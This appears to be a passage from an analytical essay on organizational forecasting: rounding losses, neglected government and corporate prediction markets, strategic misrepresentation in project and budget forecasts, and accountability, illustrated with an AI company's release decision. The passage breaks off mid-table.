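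An organization can also lose the benefit of training by rounding an estimate or putting it into words. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They wrote in a report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion. Nobody knows whether he would have decided differently if he had seen the number.

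Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, where they also measure how much accuracy forecasts lose through rounding. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to match the verbal scales that intelligence agencies use. The table shows how much worse the average Brier scores became.

| | Seven official phrases | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
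|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. Their percentage losses look very large partly because their original error scores were so low, but the pattern makes sense because rounding can only remove distinctions that a forecaster was able to make.

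Forecasters who worked alone and had no training could usefully divide the probability scale into about three categories. The project's one-hour course, which included calibration, added about 0.7 of a category. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the analysis controlled for overall accuracy. These results come close to testing calibration training, but they concern the accuracy of forecasts, not the quality of decisions.

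Rounding can affect the AI company's release decision. Suppose its briefings use only "low", "medium" and "high", each covering a third of the probability scale. The midpoint of "low" is about 17%, below the company's 20% threshold. The adviser's old estimate of 10% and her new one of 25% both become "low", so the company releases the model and loses the 12 that training would have saved. If the briefings use only "unlikely" and "likely", with midpoints of 25% and 75%, the company will delay every model, even one with a 1% chance of being dangerous. US intelligence's seven phrases have a boundary at 20%, so using them wouldn't change this decision, but they could hide a difference that mattered to a company with a threshold of 10% or 30%.

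People may also choose differently when they read a number instead of a phrase with the same intended meaning. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security officials fictional proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages. For example, some officials read that a key assumption was "likely" to be true, while others read that it had a 65% chance of being true.

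In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 when the probabilities were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. In another group, 208 officials considered three different proposals, and numbers did not significantly change their overall support. The officials did pay attention to the probabilities, generally supporting proposals with good odds and opposing those with poor ones. But the proposals had no right answers, so greater caution was not necessarily an improvement. The experiment did not include any training.

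Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also asked people to estimate probabilities themselves. Those who had to use numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if they were already poor forecasters. Friedman's later survey found no meaningful difference between the two formats. An organization that switches from words to numbers will give its decision-makers clearer estimates, but if the earlier result is right, it will also have more reason to train the people who make those estimates.

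## Whether organizations use the forecasts they have

An organization that ignores the forecasts it already has will gain little from making them better calibrated. US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for about ten years, but their analysts hardly ever cited it. Google and Hewlett-Packard both ran markets that forecast better than the companies' usual methods, then let them lapse.

### The US intelligence prediction market

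The market opened in 2010 on the government's classified network. Staff traded contracts on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. They traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. If a contract's price was 60% of what it would pay out if the event happened, that implied the event had a chance of about 60%.

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the prediction market. But one interviewee thought that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, or about one report for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts. This is one person's estimate, but even a figure several times higher would be very small compared with the number of forecasts.

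The market also had no agency to run it permanently. IARPA, the intelligence community's research arm, had helped launch it and needed another body to take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole community, ran it for a time, then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running an established system was outside their job of developing new methods, and the funding ran out in 2020.

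Analysts made even less use of forecasts from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include these forecasts in a finished report. The project's training module did circulate among analysts.

Training was probably easier to adopt because an analyst can take a course without anyone else changing how they work. A crowd forecast needs an office to run the platform, an analyst willing to cite the forecast and a reader who wants to see it. The module circulated, but that doesn't show how many analysts completed it or whether their reports improved.

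### Why analysts ignored it

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or read intelligence analysis and knew about the forecasting programmes. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers sorted the answers into five possible obstacles, and one interviewee could mention several.

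| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by citing the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers don't find numerical probabilities useful |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and readers don't know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Analysts are too busy to try a new platform |
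| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust unfamiliar methods |

Some interviewees thought analysts had reasons to avoid the market. It gave a junior analyst's trades the same weight as a senior one's, which threatened people whose standing depended on their expertise. It would also have created a record of who had been wrong. One interviewee speculated that this would worry mid-level officials.

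Others thought the forecasts were accurate but irrelevant to their decisions. One said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. In the cost-loss model, the difference matters only if the decision threshold lies between the two figures, and forecasters can't know where the threshold is unless they ask. Another complained that the tools' designers wanted to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". If so, calibration training would have had the same problem, since it too can only make the estimates more accurate.

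Nearly half of the interviewees blamed ignorance of the forecasts' value. One former analyst had no idea the market was useful and thought its participants were bored colleagues without a real job.

Many interviewees thought that a senior official who asked for the forecasts could solve most of this. Analysts would then have a professional reason to cite them, and an office would have a reason to pay for them. Sixty percent also supported a rule that analysts must mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would follow the rule only as a formality.

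These interviews give only a rough idea of why the market failed. Samotin and colleagues found most of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts, so the group is unlikely to be typical of intelligence staff. The researchers chose the five categories in advance, which could hide other explanations. The interviewees could also be wrong about what the obstacles were.

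Another problem is that the main question was how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, so the researchers often had to infer an obstacle from a proposed remedy. For example, they list the need for a senior champion under "lack of interest", but someone could recommend a champion for almost any neglected programme. With 25 interviews, the gap between 60% and 48% is a difference of three people, so the division between the top three obstacles and the bottom two is much more reliable than the order within each group.

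### Was the market more accurate?

The case for using the market rested partly on a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, which found the market more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. The reports seldom contained numbers, so five analysts who hadn't worked on them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. They gave their own forecast before reading it, and afterwards updated both figures to take account of newer information.

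*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) reanalysed the data. The table shows average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast before seeing the report | 0.194 |
| Reader's estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimate, updated | 0.238 |
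| Reader's own forecast, updated | 0.150 |

The market clearly beat the readers' estimates of what the reports implied, but it did no better than the readers' own forecasts, which each reader had made alone. After the update, the readers may have been slightly ahead, although that difference could be due to chance.

Mandel suspects that the study mostly measured how hard it is to turn a long report into a single number. The readers also seem to have mixed in their own views, because their estimates of what the reports implied correlated at 0.52 with their own forecasts. The readers varied widely in skill, with average scores from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports would look better or worse depending on who read them.

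Even if the traders' advantage was real, it might not have come from pooling their opinions. Traders chose which questions to answer and when to update, while analysts usually wrote on assigned subjects to a deadline. Traders also learned how accurate they had been, which Mandel notes is a form of personal calibration training.

None of this shows that the reports were as good as the market. Mandel recommends a direct test in which analysts and the market answer the same questions. Until someone runs one, an analyst can reasonably doubt that the market would improve a report, though few of the sceptics the interviewees described seem to have known about these technical objections.

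The evidence for the Good Judgment Project is stronger, but it compares the project with another crowd of forecasters, the classified market, and doesn't show how either compares with intelligence reports. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) cites the project's co-leader, Philip Tetlock, for the claim that the project beat the market by 25 to 30%.

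### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Participants state probabilities directly instead of trading contracts, and the site ranks them by accuracy. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. Only about 200 took part regularly each month. Forecasters could use only public information and had 30 to 40 questions to choose from at a time.

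The platform continued to grow, reaching 19,000 forecasts by November 2021, according to Ciocca and colleagues. In early 2023 INFER (2023), a forecasting programme that serves the US government, reported that the platform had 2,000 forecasters. In the same announcement, it said the two platforms would ask some of the same questions, including some about AI.

Ciocca and colleagues suggest that Cosmic Bazaar could be a model for the United States, and praise how widely British officials take part in it. But the failed US market had attracted about twice as many people and, over a longer period, ten times as many forecasts. These accounts don't show whether Cosmic Bazaar did better, because none of them includes how often reports cited it or which decisions it affected. An INFER researcher said that both platforms had helped policymakers, but the announcement includes no examples.

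Ciocca and colleagues also asked 25 current and former officials how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform in the next five to ten years, and the average answer was 74%. These seem to be largely the same interviews that Samotin and colleagues used, since some of the quotations match. Whether 74% was a good forecast depends on what counts as adoption. INFER opened to the public in February 2022 with the National Intelligence Council's backing, and has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative. If opening a platform is enough, the officials were right almost at once, though the old market had also met that standard.

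Britain's Cabinet Office (2024) advertised in August for a supplier of crowd forecasting software to combine numerical forecasts on "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice doesn't mention Cosmic Bazaar, so the department may have wanted a replacement or something separate. Some practitioners have since said that the government's internal forecasting market is closed. If they mean Cosmic Bazaar, wide participation didn't keep it open either.

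### Starting from officials' questions in Prague

Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, tried to avoid making forecasts that nobody had asked for. Before its forecasting tournament, which ran from October 2022 to March 2023, its staff met officials to find out what they needed to know. They wrote almost all of the 54 questions with 16 public institutions and ministerial departments. The subjects included housing for Ukrainian refugees, the demand for teachers, and household insolvency. Each partner received a report with the forecasts and the reasons for them.

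The staff found fewer forecastable questions than they had expected. Officials often asked about the distant future, so nobody could score the answers or reward the forecasters in time. Some topics lacked suitable data. The forecasts most likely to affect a decision were often about very specific statistics, which forecasters found dull and time-consuming to research. Over the six months, the number of people active each week fell from about 160 to 40.

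Officials often lost interest as well. Only about a quarter of promising contacts completed the process. Partners who chose a topic because it would be generally useful, or would support an argument they were already making, rarely had enough reason to act on the result.

A few partners acted on the forecasts. Some used forecasts about foreclosures while the Czech government was redesigning its debt relief process, and the Slovak finance ministry used estimates of extreme economic scenarios to check its own judgment. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in their policymaking, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it.

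The think tank's best example predates the tournament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely quoted estimates suggested that tens of thousands of refugees would arrive in the Czech Republic by the end of the year. The think tank's forecasters expected far more. Czech Priorities and a research organization used this forecast to plan for scenarios of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, and the actual number was more than 430,000. Several ministries used the resulting study to design housing, education and employment programmes.

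This is the organization's own account, and the ministries might have revised their plans anyway as refugees arrived. Still, unlike with the US market, officials had an urgent decision to make and received the forecast as part of a study they could use. The forecast also differed enough from the usual estimate to require a different plan, which a correction from 80% to 75% would not have done.

Czech Priorities also concluded that it needed officials who were curious and already thought about the future in terms of probabilities. Organizations usually give calibration training to the people who make estimates, but training the people who receive them might do more to get the estimates used. So far the idea rests on the think tank's experience, and its project didn't compare trained officials with untrained ones.

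### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

Companies have published better data on accuracy. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a large producer of fuels, chemicals and other materials. Both researchers had worked at one of the companies, and Cowgill had helped set up Google's market.

Google let all its employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as finishing a product on time. Ford asked selected staff to predict weekly car sales and which new features would appeal to focus groups. Koch invited 58 employees to make predictions, mainly about economic statistics, commodity prices and political events, and 57 took part.

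The researchers compared the markets' forecasts with those of the companies' experts. They measured accuracy by the average squared error, which works like a Brier score but also applies to quantities such as car sales.

| Forecast | Market's error compared with the experts' | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: weekly car sales | 26% lower | 10% |
| Google: demand for products | 27% lower | Less than 0.1% |
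| Koch: economic figures, in ranges | 8% lower | 0.2% |
| Koch: economic figures, above or below a threshold | 9% lower | 0.2% |

Ford's result is the most impressive, because the company already used specialists' sales forecasts to plan production. It is also the least certain, since it covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks. At Google and Koch, the "expert forecasts" were the boundaries that knowledgeable employees chose when they set up the questions, and those employees may have put less effort into them than Ford's specialists put into their forecasts.

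Google's market was too optimistic, especially about deadlines. Contracts on finishing a project on time were overpriced by about 24 cents on the dollar, after the researchers allowed for other biases. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. New employees were also more optimistic than others. After the company's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes cost three or four cents more for a day or so.

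The bias had faded by the end of the 2005–2007 period. Traders with a good record bet against it, and those with a poor record were more likely to stop trading. The market could therefore have become better calibrated even if few individuals did, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz also found signs that people learned from experience.

The organizer of Koch's market hoped for that kind of learning. He thought that his colleagues were overconfident and that trading would teach them to think in probabilities, which would improve the rest of their work. The Koch data can't show whether he was right, because the market was well calibrated from the start and the researchers didn't measure decisions elsewhere in the company.

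In a few cases, managers acted on the results. Google had failed for six straight quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had given the goal very poor odds. At a company meeting, a senior manager joked about the "lack of brown-nosing at this company". Managers then changed the plans for the team and the kind of candidate they wanted, and filled the post that quarter. Ford said that trading had helped it decide against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier. Its features market was badly calibrated, but it overrated features with lukewarm support, so a low price was still a good reason to drop one.

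Cowgill and Zitzewitz wanted to choose at random which of Google's goals would have a prediction market, to test whether the markets themselves affected projects. They calculated that Google had too few goals for the test to detect any plausible effect. Google's was one of the largest corporate markets, so most companies can't expect to measure the effect on their own decisions.

Senior managers at four companies reportedly had a prediction market closed or restricted after it predicted trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. The companies are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the details. The managers may have had legitimate reasons, such as already knowing about the problems or worrying that a bad forecast would count as inside information about the company's shares. But some may not have wanted an early public measure of how their project was going,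 in which case they would have liked a more accurate market even less.

### Why company markets rarely last

In 2021, the forecasters Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland reviewed companies' use of prediction markets for Upstart, a lending company that was considering starting one. Their review, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, found that more than 25 well-known companies had used prediction markets, mostly for a short time. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with university researchers ended. Google's closed after its main supporters left, although the company later started another.

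Yagudin and colleagues are much surer that companies abandon these markets than about why. Cost is one possible reason. If 20 employees earning $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the answer costs $1,000 to $40,000, and many answers aren't worth that much. A better sales forecast doesn't necessarily help anyone sell more, and managers who learn that a project will be late may already be doing all they can. Even a 20% improvement in the quality of decisions might be too small to notice, so a company could drop a market worth keeping.

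Other explanations concern how a market affects employees and managers. Some employees lose in it, and it gives them a reason to hope that colleagues' projects fail. It also shows that managers are worse at predicting than their confidence suggests.

Calibration training might help a little if companies drop prediction markets because the forecasts aren't worth the cost, since a few trained people are cheaper than a market. It won't help if managers drop the markets because the forecasts are unwelcome.

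Yagudin and colleagues offer an argument for the first explanation. Employees take their knowledge with them when they change companies, so if prediction markets were highly valuable, the practice should have spread. But it would spread this way only if the managers who approve it also benefited. The four closures suggest that a market can be valuable to a company and awkward for the company's managers. Four anonymous cases can't show how common this is, and a market that loses its participants attracts less notice than one a manager shuts down.

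The review advised Upstart against an internal market, except perhaps for limited purposes such as forecasting the wider economy. It recommended outside forecasters for questions that need little inside knowledge. The authors had an interest in that recommendation, because their own forecasting group is among the suppliers the review lists, but the recommendation also fits the history of internal markets.

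### Forecasts as a way to expose disagreement

Some people who have tried to introduce forecasting in government think their colleagues worry too much about accuracy. They argue that a minister will rarely care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. In their view, a numerical forecast is most useful when it shows that two people in the same meeting disagree.

Suppose two executives at an AI company both say that outsiders are "unlikely" to defeat a new model's safeguards, but one means a 5% chance and the other means 35%. If the company should delay whenever the chance is above 20%, their estimates lead to different decisions. Once they state their numbers, they can see that they disagree and ask what each knows that the other doesn't.

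Vague words can hide such differences. When Ciocca and colleagues asked officials what percentage they would assign to "moderately likely", most answers fell between 50% and 75%. Nearly all the officials also thought that analysts who disagreed with a crowd forecast should explain why. One told Samotin and colleagues that this would make it harder to politicize or cherry-pick an analysis as it moved up the hierarchy. But most of the officials were giving opinions about a practice they had seldom seen.

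The tournament that Mellers and colleagues analysed comes closer to testing whether exposing disagreement is enough. It suggests not, since seeing other people's estimates helped forecasters much less than working in teams did. If the same is true of a policy meeting, most of the benefit will come from discussing the estimates. However, the tournament measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether such discussions lead to better decisions.

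Accuracy also matters. Czech ministries benefited from the refugee forecast because it was roughly right when the usual estimates were far too low. Even if everyone at a meeting had openly compared those estimates, they could still have planned for only tens of thousands of people.

Calibration also affects how informative a disagreement is. If one executive says 95% and another says 75%, they may have different evidence, or the same evidence but different habits of expressing confidence. Training that made both well calibrated would reduce the second kind of difference, so the remaining gaps would be more worth discussing. This could be a good reason to train a whole team together, though the idea still needs testing.

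A company could find out which disagreements matter by asking its executives what probability would make them delay the release, before anyone gives an estimate. If they agree on 20%, estimates of 40% and 80% both support a delay, so the executives don't need to resolve the difference. They should spend most of the meeting on a disagreement between 10% and 30%, because those estimates lead to different decisions.

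## What incentives do to forecasts, and what changing them achieves

A well-calibrated analyst can still report a number she doesn't believe. If her manager wants to release a model, she may say its safeguards are stronger than she thinks. Calibration training won't stop her, because her judgment is already sound. How much training can help an institution therefore depends on how much of its forecasting error comes from honest mistakes. The best data on this come from transport planning and government budgets, where forecasters often gain from a wrong forecast.

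### A model of shading

Suppose an analyst believes there is a 70% chance that a model's safeguards will hold for a month. Call her belief p and the figure she reports r. She gains b × r by pleasing her manager, who likes high figures, and loses a × (r − p)² for inaccuracy:

payoff = b × r − a × (r − p)²

The second term is what a Brier score would cost her. If she believes p and reports r, she expects a Brier score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p) on the 0-to-1 scale, and only the first part depends on what she says. So a measures how much her score matters to her, and b how much her manager's approval does. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, her options look like this:

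| Reported chance that the safeguards hold | Gain from approval | Loss from inaccuracy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (her belief) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

She does best by saying 90%. Every extra point earns her the same approval but costs more accuracy than the point before, and she stops where the two are equal:

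r = p + b / (2a)

With these figures, she adds 20 points to her real estimate of the chance of no break-in, up to the limit of 100%. If the company should delay whenever the chance of a break-in is above 20%, it should delay when she believes the chance is 30%, but it releases because she reports 10%.

Suppose a course lowers her belief from 85% to an accurate 70%, and the probability she reports from 100% to 90%. Her belief has improved by 15 points and her report by 10, but the company releases the model either way.

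The company could instead double the weight on accuracy or halve the reward for pleasing the manager. Either change would halve the shading to 10 points, but only removing the reward would end the shading completely. Under a proper scoring rule, someone who cares only about the score does best by forecasting honestly, but employees rarely care only about the score.

Managers who know that she adds 20 points could subtract them, but that would only partly work. She reports everything she thinks is at least 80% likely as 100%, so they can't tell whether she believes 80% or 99%. And if the company judges her by the corrected figure, she will add another 20 points to cancel the correction.

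Shading is hard to recognise in a prediction log because honest optimism can produce the same pattern. Both upward shading and optimism make an analyst's figures too high across the whole scale, so even events she gives 30% might happen only 10% of the time. Overconfidence looks different, because it makes figures too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom. To tell shading from optimism, the company could collect some estimates anonymously and compare them with the signed ones. The gap would be a rough measure of shading, and training could address any error left in the anonymous estimates. In a team of five, though, few people would trust the anonymity.

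### Optimism or lying?

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about which of the two explains cost overruns on railways and bridges. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final cost of 258 transport projects with the estimate available when the authorities decided to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. If planners had merely been imprecise, they would have overestimated about as often as they underestimated.

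Bent Flyvbjerg, who has written most of the influential work on the subject, distinguishes two sources of such a bias. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to expect things to go better than experience warrants. In strategic misrepresentation, planners deliberately give a low figure because a realistic one would stop the project from going ahead. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls both deception, but describes optimism as self-deception. In the model, optimism is an error in p, and misrepresentation is the effect of b.

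In their 2002 article, Flyvbjerg and colleagues favor lying over honest error as the explanation for low cost estimates. They argue that honest forecasters should learn from their mistakes, yet estimates had not improved with experience. Rail projects also exceeded their estimated costs by an average of 44.7%, compared with 20.4% for roads. They suggest this is because rail promoters more often have to win a vote, while American highway departments get much of their budget by formula and want to know what their roads will really cost. Forecasters and managers also talked about misrepresentation in two interview studies, one American and one British, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013).

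Other explanations are possible. Railways may overrun more because they are harder to build. Planners may fail to learn because large projects take so long that the people who made the estimates have moved on before the final cost is known. Forecasters don't mention optimism as a main cause when they explain their errors, but *Survival of the Unfittest* concedes that people may be unaware of their own optimism. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they have not conclusively proved lying, although their abstract states that error cannot explain the pattern.

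Critics, including Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, give more weight to bad ground, poor management and changes in a project's scope. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave out foreseeable costs, such as safety measures, at the start and add them gradually once the project is under way, so a later addition can be part of the deception.

Selection could also produce overruns without any bias in the estimates. Suppose two rival rail lines would each cost £1 billion, and honest planners are equally likely to estimate £0.8 billion or £1.2 billion for each. If the government builds the line that looks cheaper, three times out of four it will pick one estimated at £0.8 billion, which will then run over budget. An AI company that chooses among several projects by their promised results should expect some disappointment for the same reason.

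Flyvbjerg later proposed, in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), that optimism mainly explains errors in small projects that senior managers ignore, and that political bias dominates in big strategic ones. If he is right, calibration training will work best on estimates for the small projects, which matter least to senior managers.

### Taking the estimate out of the planner's hands

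Britain tried a remedy that doesn't depend on who is right. Since 2003 the Treasury has required reference-class forecasting for large projects. Officials check how far similar finished projects exceeded their estimates and raise the new budget accordingly, instead of adding up the expected cost of each part. The Good Judgment Project taught its forecasters to use base rates in the same way, but British planners are required to do so.

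In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) examines whether the rule worked. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The share of British projects finished within budget was also 12% above target, while the share of American projects, which were not required to use the method, was 17% below it.

The comparison over time is rough because the government had not kept records of the older projects. Park instead took the 38% from an earlier Treasury review of large public procurements and compared it with 39 more recent projects. The American comparison makes a general improvement in construction a less likely explanation, but the two countries differ in other ways besides this rule.

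A smaller overrun also doesn't mean a cheaper railway. If planners estimate £100 million and the project costs £138 million, the overrun is 38%. If the Treasury raises the budget to £131 million and the project still costs £138 million, the overrun is 5%. The higher budget helps a minister deciding whether to build, because it is close to what the project will cost. It saves money only if it leads her to reject or change some projects, and we can't tell from the overrun figures whether it does. Park also reports the worry that builders will spend a generous budget because it is available, and that planners who expect an uplift will lower their own estimates further, just as the analyst would add back the 20 points.

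Park asked whether the method can reduce deliberate bias, a question on which its two main advocates disagreed. Flyvbjerg thought it would help little where politics was the main cause of error. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work with Amos Tversky inspired the method, told Park that it should reduce every kind of bias, as long as an independent agency does the checking, because it relies directly on past results. The British figures fit Kahneman's view better. But they show only that the totals became more accurate, and if much of the original bias was unintentional, Flyvbjerg would have predicted an improvement too.

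The method needs a group of similar finished cases. Britain has built many roads, but an AI company preparing to release a model with new abilities may have no similar past releases to compare it with.

### Budgets and the people who forecast them

Finance ministries publish forecasts every year, and their governments have an interest in those forecasts being optimistic. If the official forecast predicts that the deficit will disappear, the government doesn't need to raise taxes or cut spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened.

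| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by | Economic growth too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

Forecasts were also more optimistic during booms, which governments tended to treat as permanent. In 2001 the White House expected surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to cut taxes and increase spending. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of the same size.

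Greater optimism about more distant years could be honest or deliberate. When less is known about a year, wishful thinking is easier, but it is also harder to show that a minister chose a guess because it was convenient. Cases where incentives differed between countries or changed are better evidence of why forecasts are optimistic.

Euro members have to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most of those that broke the limit forecast every year until the 2010 crisis that they would soon be back under it. Frankel found that euro members' budget forecasts two years ahead were more optimistic than other countries' by about 0.9% of GDP. He concludes that governments met the rule by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies. Countries still trying to join had to show actual results to get in, and he found no excess optimism in their budget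 forecasts, although their growth forecasts were too high. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them after adopting a stricter target that it was anxious not to miss.

Frankel's evidence on the euro rule is weaker than his evidence of general optimism. The differences between euro members and other countries at one and three years could be due to chance. He also reports that the rule made forecasts worse mainly in booms, but the equations he uses to test this leave out any effect of booms on countries outside the euro, so they can't show that the rule was the cause.

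Not every ministry biases its forecasts. *Ex post evaluation of the official short term fiscal forecasts* (2024), from Finland's National Audit Office, found the finance ministry about as accurate as other forecasters. A Council of the EU document reports that Austria's fiscal watchdog found no systematic bias in official forecasts from 2005 to 2023. Officials who will have to explain a missed forecast next year may value accuracy enough to resist a minister who hopes for better figures.

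### What independent forecasters achieve

Frankel's preferred remedy is to assign the forecasting to people with nothing to gain from the result. In Chile, one panel of experts estimates how far output is from its long-run trend, and another estimates the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. When output and copper prices are above trend, the government has to save the extra revenue. Elected politicians still decide taxes and spending, but they can't decide for themselves that a boom is permanent.

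Chile's official forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget a year ahead. Frankel credits the institutions that Chile set up in 2000. But the averages cover 1977 to 2009, mostly before the reform, so Chile's forecasters may have been cautious all along.

Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) provide better evidence in *Does oversight pay off?* They studied 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Many of these countries set up independent fiscal institutions at different times, so the study could compare countries that had just created one with others that hadn't yet. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts fell after four to five. The delay suggests that governments changed their behaviour as they came to expect scrutiny. But the institutions' economists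 will also catch honest mistakes, so part of the gain may have come from better judgment.

Making forecasters independent doesn't help much if they still depend on the government for information. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) examined forecasts for 15 European countries by the European Commission and the OECD, and found some of the same faults as in the governments' own forecasts. The agencies' staff knew less than the ministries did, and may have absorbed the bias in the official figures while trying to learn from them. Similarly, an outside evaluator who has only an AI company's own test results may accept biased figures in good faith.

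Politicians can also choose what the forecaster has to forecast. US politicians have passed temporary tax cuts that they openly intended to extend, which forced the Congressional Budget Office to project only a small loss of revenue.

Even an honest forecast may not change what a government does. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 working fiscal councils at the end of 2024. Yet when the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) surveyed Europe's councils, just over a quarter thought their country was likely to keep fully to its spending target that year.

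### Clients who buy confidence, critics who punish it

The market can also put pressure on forecasters. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran a series of experiments in which people sold advice to customers. Advisers expressed too much confidence, which helped them sell. They became even more overconfident when they competed with other advisers for customers, even when some advisers were better than others.

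A consultant who takes a calibration course and starts saying 70% instead of 90% may lose clients to one who doesn't. Clients can remedy this by keeping a record of each adviser's forecasts and paying for accuracy, but a client who meets an adviser for the first time can judge only by how confident the adviser sounds. This is another reason to train the people who receive forecasts.

Intelligence analysts face almost the opposite pressure, to hedge in case a confident estimate turns out wrong, which may be one reason the Canadian reports were underconfident. Kelly and Mandel's study of a training course partly tested this explanation. They expected the analysts to be overconfident before the course because nobody would hold them to account for their answers about city populations. The analysts were overconfident in their ranges but not in their true/false answers, so fear of blame can't fully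 explain analysts' caution.

The pressure on an agency can also reverse. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics blame intelligence agencies for missing a threat and then for raising a false alarm. An analyst who adjusts to the latest scandal will shade threat estimates upwards for a few years and then downwards. Tetlock and Mellers want rival political camps to agree in advance on how to measure accuracy, so that neither can blame every error on politics.

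### Answering for results or for reasoning

Making people answer for their forecasts doesn't necessarily improve them. Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always changes decisions, but not always for the better, and that it can make people conform to the views of whoever they answer to. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. An analyst whose manager has already announced a release date doesn't have such an audience.

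The review also favoured holding people accountable for how they reached a judgment instead of whether it turned out right, and most laboratory studies supported this. People who answer only for results may be unable to decide or may persist with earlier mistakes. But most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers.

The Good Judgment Project ran a longer test in the last year of its tournament. It gave 1,850 volunteers 90 minutes of training, then randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of accountability for ten months. The first group was accountable for outcomes and received Brier scores as questions closed. The second group was accountable for process. Half of each member's monthly score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their explanations.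 The third group was accountable for both process and outcomes, weighted equally.

| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2) | Readings of an explanation that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

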